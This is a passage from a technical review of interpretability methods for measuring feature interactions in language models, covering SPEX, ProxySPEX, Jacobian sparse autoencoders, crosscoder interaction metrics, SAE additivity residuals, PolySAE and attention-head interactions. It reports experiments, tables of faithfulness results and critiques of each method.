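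Every set of words also has a label, found by adding its words' labels digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0. For "never" and "fails", 11 + 10 gives 01. The 64 possible sets fall into four groups of 16, one for each label. With only four runs, the coefficients within a group collide: SPEX can measure their sum but not the individual values. For group 01, the sum is

[1 − (−0.5) + 1.5 − (−1)]/4 = 1

Since large coefficients are rare, a group with a large sum probably contains just one. To identify it, one can rerun the four masks with "never" switched from kept to masked or from masked to kept. This reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains "never", and the sum changes from 1 to −1. Switching "fails" does the same, while switching any other word leaves the sum at 1. The coefficient therefore belongs to the set containing "never" and "fails".

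For a text of 1,000 words, switching words one at a time would take 1,000 rounds. SPEX can do it in 55 by switching groups of words chosen with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications. Each small set of words produces its own pattern of sign changes, and a standard decoding algorithm recovers the set from the pattern.

Smaller coefficients in the same group can make some of the signs wrong, and the code can correct a limited number of errors. In the experiments, the number of words in the set plus the number of wrong signs could be at most five. SPEX can therefore find a pair despite three wrong signs, but a five-word interaction only if every sign is right. (A refinement retries the least certain signs, which makes the search more tolerant.)

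SPEX repeats the procedure with three independent sets of labels. When it decodes a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from its group under each set. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its group, so SPEX continues until it can decode nothing more. The surrogate is the sum of the decoded terms, from which one can calculate dividends or Shapley scores.

The real labels had eight digits, giving 256 masks per round. Explaining a 1,000-word text takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs of the model, where 56 counts the original round and the 55 switches. A 100-word text takes 31,488 runs, so the number of runs grows slowly with length. But each run takes longer on a longer text, and the model has to process about 43 million words to explain one 1,000-word review. Kang and colleagues describe the practical limit as around 1,000 features, although their reviews had up to 2,047 words.

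### Faithfulness and the order of interactions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, and on two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. They treated each sentence as a feature in HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They treated each word as a feature in DROP, whose questions require operations such as counting or sorting the facts in a paragraph.

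Faithfulness was measured on 10,000 random masks per input. In the table, each column for orders one to four gives the best results from surrogates that include every set of features up to that order. A dash means the calculation was too large or no result was reported.

| Input | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | SPEX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
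| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – | 0.97 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | – | 0.63 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | – | – | 0.55 |

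For the longest reviews, SPEX improved on the best single-feature method by 0.12, or about 20%. Its advantage comes from handling inputs that are too long for exhaustive methods. When a full third-order fit was possible, that fit could match or outperform SPEX, as it did for HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences.

The columns also give an estimate of how much variance comes from each interaction order, because when all masks are equally likely, the best order-k surrogate explains exactly the variance at orders up to k. In reviews of 16 to 31 words, single words account for about 75% of the variance, pairs for 18% and triples for 5%. In HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, single sentences account for 38%, pairs for 25%, triples for 14% and sets of four for 7%. The remaining 16% comes from higher orders or from errors in the fit. These errors should be small, because the number of runs was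 close to or above the number of possible masks.

DistilBERT's sentiment scores are thus mostly additive, while most of the variance in Llama's answers comes from interactions between sentences. No single figure for interaction order therefore applies to language models in general. The two cases differ in model, task and type of feature, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most.

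These exhaustive fits are better evidence about interaction order than the sets that SPEX returns. Kang and colleagues set the limit of five because most of the large coefficients they saw involved fewer than five features. With that limit, the decoder has little chance of finding larger interactions. High faithfulness limits how much the search can have missed, but at a faithfulness of 0.71, more than a quarter of the variance is unexplained.

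SPEX found an average of 370 coefficients in reviews of 8 to 15 words but only 82 in reviews of more than 1,000 words. This is probably because more of the small coefficients in longer reviews share each group and mask one another, not because longer reviews have fewer interactions.

### Agreement with human annotations

In HotpotQA, people have marked the sentences needed to answer each question, at most three per question in this test. For each of the ten strongest interactions on each input, Kang and colleagues calculated the fraction of its sentences that people had marked, then averaged the fractions. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf (a version of Faith-Shap that weights all masks equally) at every number of model runs tested. In one input of 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction SPEX found consisted of the three marked sentences.

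That example is impressive because 128 sentences have 341,376 possible triples. The average is less informative because a pair of marked sentences scores as highly as all three. A method can do well by finding relevant sentences without showing that the model combined them. The labels also mark the sentences a person needs to find the answer, and a model that can answer without them might not use them.

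In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose stricter standards, including blinded expert review with deliberately irrelevant interactions mixed in, and tests on at least dozens of tasks. They include SPEX, which Yu helped develop, among the methods for language models that struggle to meet some of these standards.

### ProxySPEX and the subset rate

A method that needs tens of thousands of runs is impractical for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold by using the fact that the subsets of a large interaction usually have large coefficients too.

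To measure this, they list the k largest Walsh coefficients. For each set on the list, they remove one feature at a time and count how many of the resulting smaller sets are also on the list. The direct subset rate is the average of these fractions:

rate = (1/k) Σ (subsets of S with one feature removed that are on the list) / |S|

The constant counts as 1. Suppose the list contains the constant, word 1, word 2 and the pair of words 1 and 3. Each single word also scores 1, because removing it leaves the constant, which is on the list. The pair scores ½, because word 1 is on the list and word 3 is not. The rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4 = 7/8.

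The invented "never fails" function has a lower rate, (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3, because its list contains the constant, "impress" and the pair, but neither "never" nor "fails" alone. If the score were instead −1 when "fails" appears without "never" and 1 otherwise, the constant, both words and the pair would all have coefficients of size ½, and the rate would be 1.

Butler and colleagues measured the rate on 20 inputs from each of two tasks: classifying film reviews with DistilBERT and matching images to captions with CLIP. They ran SPEX on each input until its faithfulness exceeded 0.9. The rate was above 80% for every list length they tried.

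Single words raise the rate automatically. A list of 200 coefficients containing the constant, 149 single words and 50 pairs would score 75% even if none of the words in the pairs were on the list individually. A rate calculated only for pairs and larger sets would be a better test.

The rate can also be high even when the smaller groups have no separate roles. The AND of five words, for example, has a rate of 1 because every subset has a Walsh coefficient of the same size. The finding suggests that the interactions in these models resemble AND and OR more than parity, but it is weaker evidence about whether they involve few words.

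### Finding interactions with boosted trees

Like ProxySHAP, ProxySPEX trains boosted decision trees to predict the model's outputs on random masks. It then calculates the trees' Walsh coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. An optional last step refits these coefficients to the original outputs.

Trees are good at finding interactions whose subsets also affect the score, because they are built one split at a time. If masking "fails" raises the average score, a tree can split on "fails" first and then split on "never" only where "fails" is present. In a pure double negative, neither word changes the average score by itself, so a first split on either one doesn't improve the tree's fit.

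Butler and colleagues confirmed this with synthetic functions. Boosted trees did much better than linear models, random forests and small neural networks when every interaction came with all its subsets, but did poorly on functions made of ten random five-feature interactions with no smaller terms. The method's efficiency depends on interactions coming with their subsets, so it could miss interactions that don't.

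In tests on real inputs (long film reviews, HotpotQA, DROP and image captions), ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a sparse linear model. The tenfold reduction in model runs made it only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP.

About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set of tree coefficients. The reviews had 256 to 512 words, so this list was shorter than one with a score for every word. However, Butler and colleagues warn that people find interactions harder to read than single-word scores.

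Thies and colleagues point out that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees rather than those of the language model. The time needed to extract Walsh coefficients also grows exponentially with tree depth, so ProxySPEX has to cut the calculation short. ProxySHAP avoids both problems when its correction is used.

### Masks that remove half the text

SPEX and ProxySPEX both measure faithfulness on masks that keep each word with probability ½. For a 1,000-word text, almost all such masks keep between 450 and 550 words. The test therefore almost never includes the full text or versions missing only a few words, which are usually what a user wants to understand.

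These masks also give more weight to low-order interactions. A phrase of ten words appears whole in only one mask in 1,024. If its presence adds 10 to the score, it contributes about 0.1 to the variance, while a single word that adds 1 contributes 0.25. A surrogate could ignore the phrase and lose very little faithfulness, but be wrong by nearly 10 on the full text.

Another test by Kang and colleagues partly addresses this. Starting from the full input, they used each surrogate to choose the features whose removal should change the output most. On long inputs, removing the features SPEX chose changed the output more than removing those chosen by single-feature methods. This shows that SPEX finds influential words when few words are removed, but not that it accurately predicts the model's outputs for those inputs.

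Qin and colleagues defend masking words with a special token, such as masking "green" in "He is a green hand", arguing that it removes a word's meaning without creating an unnatural input. This is reasonable when one word in a sentence is masked, but much less so when half the words in a review are.

### Larger models and reasoning models

The open language models in these experiments are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Butler and colleagues give the size of their question-answering models as eight billion parameters in the main text but three billion in the appendix. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports sparse AND-OR patterns in four models with three to seven billion parameters, based on 20 inputs.

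Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o mini, using an altered trolley problem. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

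A small Llama model did about as badly on the same prompt, answering 11.8% correctly. For this model, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in a final sentence about not having stretched before pulling the lever. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This supports the finding that the sentence hurt accuracy, but it does not test any particular interaction within the sentence.

The amount of computation required is a major obstacle to similar measurements on larger models. *Focus-LIME* (2026) notes that even a linear surrogate needs more runs as the number of features grows, while a fixed budget of tokens allows fewer runs on a longer text. If the computation per run is proportional to length, doubling the text cuts the number of runs per feature to a quarter. The shortage is worse for interactions because there are many more of them to estimate than individual features.

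*RoPE-LIME* (2026) explains a large reasoning model's output without running that model repeatedly. It keeps the output fixed and uses a smaller open model to calculate how probable that output is when parts of the prompt are removed. It then fits a linear surrogate to these probabilities, so it scores only single features, and the scores describe how the smaller model responds to the prompt.

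## Interactions between learned features inside a network

Masking words shows how a language model combines parts of its input. To understand how the model works, researchers also need to know how it combines its internal features, which they commonly find with sparse autoencoders.

At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an activation. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activation h as a sum of dictionary features:

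h ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ, zᵢ measures how active the feature is on this token, and b is a constant. The dictionary may contain tens of thousands of features, but training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. Many of the features respond to something recognisable, such as the first part of contractions like "didn't".

The sum describes only the activation. Later parts of the network apply nonlinear operations to it, so the features' effects on the output may not be additive.

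### Dependence and interaction

An output feature can depend on several input features that do not interact. If y = 2x₁ + 3x₂, the Jacobian entries for y (its first derivatives) are always 2 and 3. If y = x₁x₂, the entry for x₁ is x₂, so the effect of x₁ changes with x₂. A nonzero Jacobian entry therefore shows only dependence; two input features interact if the entry for one changes with the other.

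Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to find features with few dependencies. They worked on the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. They trained one autoencoder on the activations x that enter the MLP and another on the activations y that leave it, using the loss

error(x) + error(y) + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

The first two terms are the mean squared errors of the two reconstructions. Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j, k is the number of features that each autoencoder keeps active per token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

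With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But each autoencoder keeps only its k largest features and sets the rest to zero. With k = 32, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token can be nonzero. That block has a simple formula:

J = (E W₂) φ′ (W₁ D)

D contains the directions of the active input features, W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weights, φ′ contains the slopes of its neurons, and E contains the encoder weights of the active output features. Training a pair of autoencoders this way took 72 minutes on a small model, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary autoencoder.

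The formula also shows how interactions arise. For a given set of active features, only φ′, the slope of a neuron's activation function, can vary. This slope depends on the neuron's total input, so one feature can change another's effect by moving the neuron to a steeper or flatter part of its curve.

### Sparse Jacobians in trained and random models

Farnik and colleagues tested the method on Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The penalty greatly reduced the number of large Jacobian entries and made the reconstructions only slightly worse. Most of the change was an increase in sparsity. A penalty on absolute size could also have reduced the number of large entries by shrinking every entry, but then measures dominated by the largest entries would have fallen, and they stayed about the same.

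They then trained new autoencoders on the same language models with random weights. With or without the penalty, the Jacobians were sparser for the trained models than for the random ones. The gap was fairly small with ordinary autoencoders and substantial with the penalty, which increased sparsity more in the trained models. Sparse dependence is therefore partly learned, although most of it becomes visible only when the autoencoders are trained with the penalty. The studies of symbolic concepts had no such control.

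Because a derivative describes only small changes, Farnik and colleagues also varied one input feature over a wide range while holding the others fixed. Plotting the output against the input gave a straight line for 88% of 10,000 input-output pairs, a line with a jump to zero for 10%, and some other shape for 2%. In a larger sample, they lowered an input feature by 1 (its typical value was 2.5), and the Jacobian entry correctly predicted the size of the change in the output feature for 97.7% of pairs.

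They conclude that the MLP is approximately linear when written in terms of these features. But varying one feature at a time cannot detect an interaction. The product x₁x₂ is linear in x₁ whenever x₂ is fixed, so it would pass both tests.

A better test is whether a pair's Jacobian entry stays the same across texts, and the summary statistics suggest that it doesn't. In the 410-million-parameter model, the median pair's entry had an average size of 0.00068, and the median standard deviation across contexts was 0.00026, or 38% of that size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the ratio was about 25%. These ratios are rough because many pairs were active together only a few times. Most responses are straight lines, so a feature's own value can explain little of the variation. The rest must come from other parts of the activation, which means that features interact even in this nearly linear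 description.

The jumps probably have a different cause. Lowering an input feature can push an output feature out of the 32 largest, and the autoencoder then sets it to zero. Whether this happens depends on the other output features, so this sparsity rule can itself create interactions.

### An interaction measure from a proof

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a measure of interaction from an attempt to prove that a network performs well. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. If those features explain the network, they should allow a proof that takes less computation than running the network on every input.

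Let a_l be the network's activation at layer l, f_l the operation that produces it from the previous layer, and W_l u the crosscoder's reconstruction from feature strengths u. The reconstruction error then satisfies

‖a_l − W_l u‖ ≤ K_l ‖a_{l−1} − W_{l−1}u‖ + ‖f_l(W_{l−1}u) − W_l u‖

where K_l is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. The first term on the right is error carried over from the previous layer. The second is new error, which arises because running the layer on one reconstruction does not exactly give the next.

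To bound the new error, one compares the layer with a sum of functions g_v that each take a single feature:

‖f_l(W_{l−1}u) − W_l u‖ ≤ ‖f_l(W_{l−1}u) − Σ g_v(u_v)‖ + ‖Σ g_v(u_v) − W_l u‖

The first term on the right measures how far the layer departs from an additive function. If the features do not interact, some choice of g_v makes this term zero.

The proof uses a crude but fast choice for the MLP. Each feature j adds some amount pⱼ to a neuron's input, and the proof keeps only the largest of these contributions, from the neuron's dominant feature. The output of a ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so dropping feature j changes the neuron's output by at most |pⱼ|. Multiplying by the length of the neuron's outgoing weights w gives the interaction metric for dominant feature i and any other feature j:

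I(i, j) = ‖w‖ · |pⱼ| / N

where N is a normalising constant.

The metric is an upper bound on the interaction at a neuron, and it can be loose. Suppose a neuron with no bias receives 3 from the dominant feature and 1 from another. The four-point contrast is ReLU(4) − ReLU(3) − ReLU(1) + ReLU(0) = 0, so the features do not interact, but the metric still includes the full contribution of 1. If the second feature contributes −1 instead, the contrast is 2 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −1, and the metric is unchanged. A low value is good evidence against a strong interaction at that neuron, but a high value may only mean that several features feed into it.

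### Training a crosscoder to avoid interactions

The same paper adds the non-dominant contributions to the crosscoder's loss as a penalty. The main experiments use a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories and a crosscoder with 1,536 features. Without the penalty, the dominant feature supplied an average of 30% of the total absolute input to a neuron. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Raising the share to 80% increased the error by about 20%, and raising it to 92% increased the error by 25%.

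A second test deleted every feature contribution in one layer except each neuron's dominant one. Fidelity measured how much of the language model's performance survived, compared with deleting all the features in that layer. With a moderate penalty, the dominant features alone kept 63% of the full reconstruction's fidelity, compared with 10% without the penalty. The layer as a whole still uses many features, because the dominant feature can differ for every neuron and every token.

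Stronger penalties did more damage than the reconstruction error suggests. At the setting that raised the dominant share to 80%, the full reconstruction had only half the fidelity of the unpenalised one in that layer. The results at the moderate penalty are therefore more convincing.

The paper also measured Shapley-Taylor interactions at each neuron. Unlike the metric, these do not count additive contributions as interactions. The penalty moved much of the neurons' output from pairs of features to single features, which suggests that it reduced the interactions themselves and not only the upper limit on them.

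The metric can also help explore a dictionary. Clustering the features by their interactions gave 73 groups. A language model given descriptions of a few members of a group picked another member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the metric covers only MLPs, and the errors in the rest of the proof are still too large for the proof to guarantee anything useful about a whole model.

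### Additivity of features that are already active

Ma and colleagues measured additivity in the model's final output, so their tests include all the computation after the chosen layer. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active dictionary features at one token and removed different subsets of them. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The output was usually the difference between two logits, such as those of a correct and an incorrect verb form.

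Ma and colleagues define the SAE Additivity Residual of order r as the share of the output's variance left unexplained by the best model with interactions up to order r. When all subsets of the 16 features are equally likely, this is the share of variance in Walsh terms above order r. A first-order residual of 0.05 means that the features' separate effects explain 95% of the variance. To estimate the first-order residual, they ran 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, fitted the additive model to 256 of them and tested it on the other 128.

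The experiments covered six behaviours, including copying a name, recalling a fact and choosing a pronoun, in each of three models with four to eight billion parameters. The median first-order residual in these 18 settings ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so single features explained between 92% and 98.5% of the variance. In most settings, pairs of features accounted for more than 60% of the remaining variance.

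When Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triples, the predicted ranking of subsets was worse in all 18 settings. This does not measure the combined effect of all 560 possible triples.

The residuals in these 18 settings are low partly because Ma and colleagues measured them roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through each model, which leaves less computation in which features can interact. At the earliest layers they sampled in the same models, the residuals were between 0.11 and 0.32. For name copying in Mistral-7B, for example, the residual fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. Halving the amount removed from each feature also lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, as one would expect of a smooth function over smaller distances.

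The residual also depends on the number of features. In a smaller model, on a task that compares two numbers, it rose from 0.046 with six features to 0.087 with 20. A real token may have more active features than the 16 used in the main tests, and the measurement cannot detect interactions with features that it always leaves in place.

### Whether additivity belongs to the network or the dictionary

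Ma and colleagues tested how much the dictionary contributes by replacing the 16 feature contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. The mixtures span the same space, have the same total, and change the activation by the same average squared distance when removed, so only the division into parts differs.

| Model and behaviour | Dictionary features | Random mixtures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 |
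| Mistral-7B, pronouns | 0.024 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, comparing numbers | 0.063 | 0.178 |
| Gemma-3 4B, indirect objects | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B, comparing numbers | 0.065 | 0.066 |

The dictionary features had the lower median residual in all 18 settings, although the difference was sometimes tiny, as in the last two rows. Both columns use the same network, so additivity depends on the features as well as the network.

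However, even the random mixtures left at most 18% of the variance unexplained. Most of the additivity in these tests therefore comes from how the later layers respond to changes of this size, and would appear with almost any way of dividing the activation. The dictionary reduces the unexplained variance further, in the best cases to less than a fifth of what the random mixtures leave.

This reduction is encouraging because ordinary sparse autoencoders are not trained to make downstream effects additive. It may mean that the features match units that the network processes fairly separately. A less interesting explanation is that the dictionary concentrates an effect in one feature. If only one of the 16 features affects the output, through a nonlinear function, keeping or removing it produces two output values, which a single main effect describes exactly. Random mixing would spread that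 feature over many parts, and the nonlinearity would make those parts interact. Repeating the comparison after removing the strongest feature on each prompt would help distinguish the two explanations.

Training can also make a dictionary more additive directly. The crosscoder penalty doubled the dominant feature's share without changing the language model, and Farnik and colleagues found more linear relationships with their penalty than without it. A low interaction score from such a dictionary shows that the network can be described as nearly additive, but not that the network's own units are additive.

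Across six autoencoders trained on the same layer of one model, predictions of whether removing a subset of features would raise or lower the output were wrong more often when the additivity residual was higher. Reconstruction error had almost no relation to these mistakes.

### Combined steering

Steering means adding feature directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1 8B, each from a different layer, and tried 1,024 combinations of them. For each combination, they measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions.

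The effects of individual features predicted these results poorly. The first-order residual was 0.64. Adding pairwise effects reduced it to 0.39 and raised the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the combinations from 0.59 to 0.78. Combining the steering features that work best alone could therefore easily give worse results than expected.

Steering may not be the only reason these residuals differ so much from the earlier ones. The earlier tests removed active features at one layer and measured logits. The steering test added features at 16 layers, where each addition changes the activations that later ones modify, and measured accuracy. Features can interact in their effect on a final decision even when their effects on the underlying scores are additive, as in the five-of-ten voting rule. Measuring the logits of the correct answers under the same steering would show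 how much of the residual comes from measuring accuracy instead of logits.

Adding pairwise terms made predictions on new combinations worse in five of the 14 subjects, including law and mathematics. Ma and colleagues fitted the pairwise model's 137 coefficients to 512 combinations, so some of the model's error comes from estimating those coefficients rather than from interactions above order two.

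### Putting interactions into the dictionary

In the experiments so far, features add up to form the activation and interact afterwards. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) argue in *PolySAE* that features may already interact while forming it. Their example is "Starbucks". An ordinary dictionary has to represent it either with its own feature or as the sum of features for "star" and "coffee", and that sum would look the same if a text merely mentioned both.

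PolySAE adds products of features to the reconstruction:

h ≈ b + Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ

Here aᵢ, bᵢⱼ and cᵢⱼₖ are directions for single features, pairs and triples. Separate directions for every pair and triple would require far too many parameters, so all of them share a small set of underlying products. For GPT-2 Small, this adds about 3% to the size of the autoencoder.

The extra terms did little to improve reconstruction. Across four language models and three kinds of autoencoder, PolySAE had lower error in three of the 12 comparisons and higher error in seven. PolySAE becomes an ordinary autoencoder when the extra terms are set to zero, so strong multiplicative structure in the activations should have produced a clearer improvement.

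Text classifiers scored higher when they used PolySAE's features. With only one feature, the average lead was about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With five features, it fell to between 5 and 6 points. Part of the benefit is therefore that PolySAE puts more of the relevant information into a single feature.

Koromilas and colleagues also found that the strength of a pair's interaction term had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two features were active together, so the terms do not just reflect common combinations. A language model rated how well 70,000 of the stronger pairs matched a combined concept, and 12% scored above 0.9.

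The PolySAE steering test is weaker evidence for the interaction terms because it used only the sum of two single-feature directions, aᵢ + aⱼ, without the pair direction bᵢⱼ. Adding this sum moved the target word up the model's ranking in 230 of 324 cases, and usually worked better than adding two directions from an ordinary autoencoder. For example, adding the directions for Canada and oil led the model to write about the Keystone pipeline. These results show that PolySAE learns useful single features, but not whether the pair directions affect the model.

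### Interactions between attention heads

The experiments on MLPs leave out attention, which moves information between tokens. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to study whole attention heads in Llama-3.1 8B. They set the outputs of different subsets of heads to zero and measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. They did this separately for three groups of layers, at the beginning, middle and end of the model.

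Interactions made up a larger share of the effect in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. These heads run in parallel and cannot use each other's outputs, so they must interact through later operations or through the accuracy measure. Two heads that supply the same information would interact this way, because removing either one alone does little harm but removing both does a lot.

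Accounting for interactions also helped to choose which heads to remove. At every size tested, the models pruned with ProxySPEX answered new questions more accurately than those pruned with an additive model.

The trend with depth is the opposite of the one Ma and colleagues found for dictionary features. The two studies remove different components and measure the output differently, and removing a whole head is a much larger change than removing one feature. Conclusions about dictionary features may therefore not hold for larger components.

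### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace a model's answer to one prompt back through its internal features. To make the direct effect of one feature on another linear, the method fixes the attention patterns at the values the model computed for that prompt. The graph can therefore show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to one token rather than another.

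The missing step contains interactions by design. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use a model's weights to calculate a score sᵢⱼ for feature i at the token that is looking for information and feature j at the token that might supply it. Leaving normalisation and constants aside, the total attention score between the two tokens is

Σ zᵢz′ⱼsᵢⱼ

where zᵢ and z′ⱼ are the activities of the features at the two tokens. Every term is a product of two features, so each is an interaction of order two. The model then converts the scores for all available tokens into weights that add up to 1, which makes each weight depend on the other tokens as well. Finally, it multiplies the weight by the information it copies, which can bring in a third feature.

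Suppose an attention head gives a token a weight of 0.8 and copies from it a feature that would add 1 to a logit at full weight. A graph that holds attention fixed gives the copied feature an effect of 0.8. If removing a feature at the attending token would lower the weight to 0.1, that feature is responsible for 0.7 of the logit, but the graph leaves out its effect through the attention weight.

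Liu and Deng tested whether weights can identify features that control attention. They looked for features that, according to the scores, would direct more than 95% of a head's attention to ten other features. They then removed these features from real prompts in Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B. This typically changed attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparison feature of similar size. Features that the scores identified as strong targets of attention had 9 to 37 times the effect of their comparison features.

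These effects are large, and a graph with fixed attention would miss them. But each test removed only one feature, so it confirms that the feature influences attention without identifying which other feature it interacts with. To test a particular pair, one would calculate the four-point contrast of the attention score for those two features.
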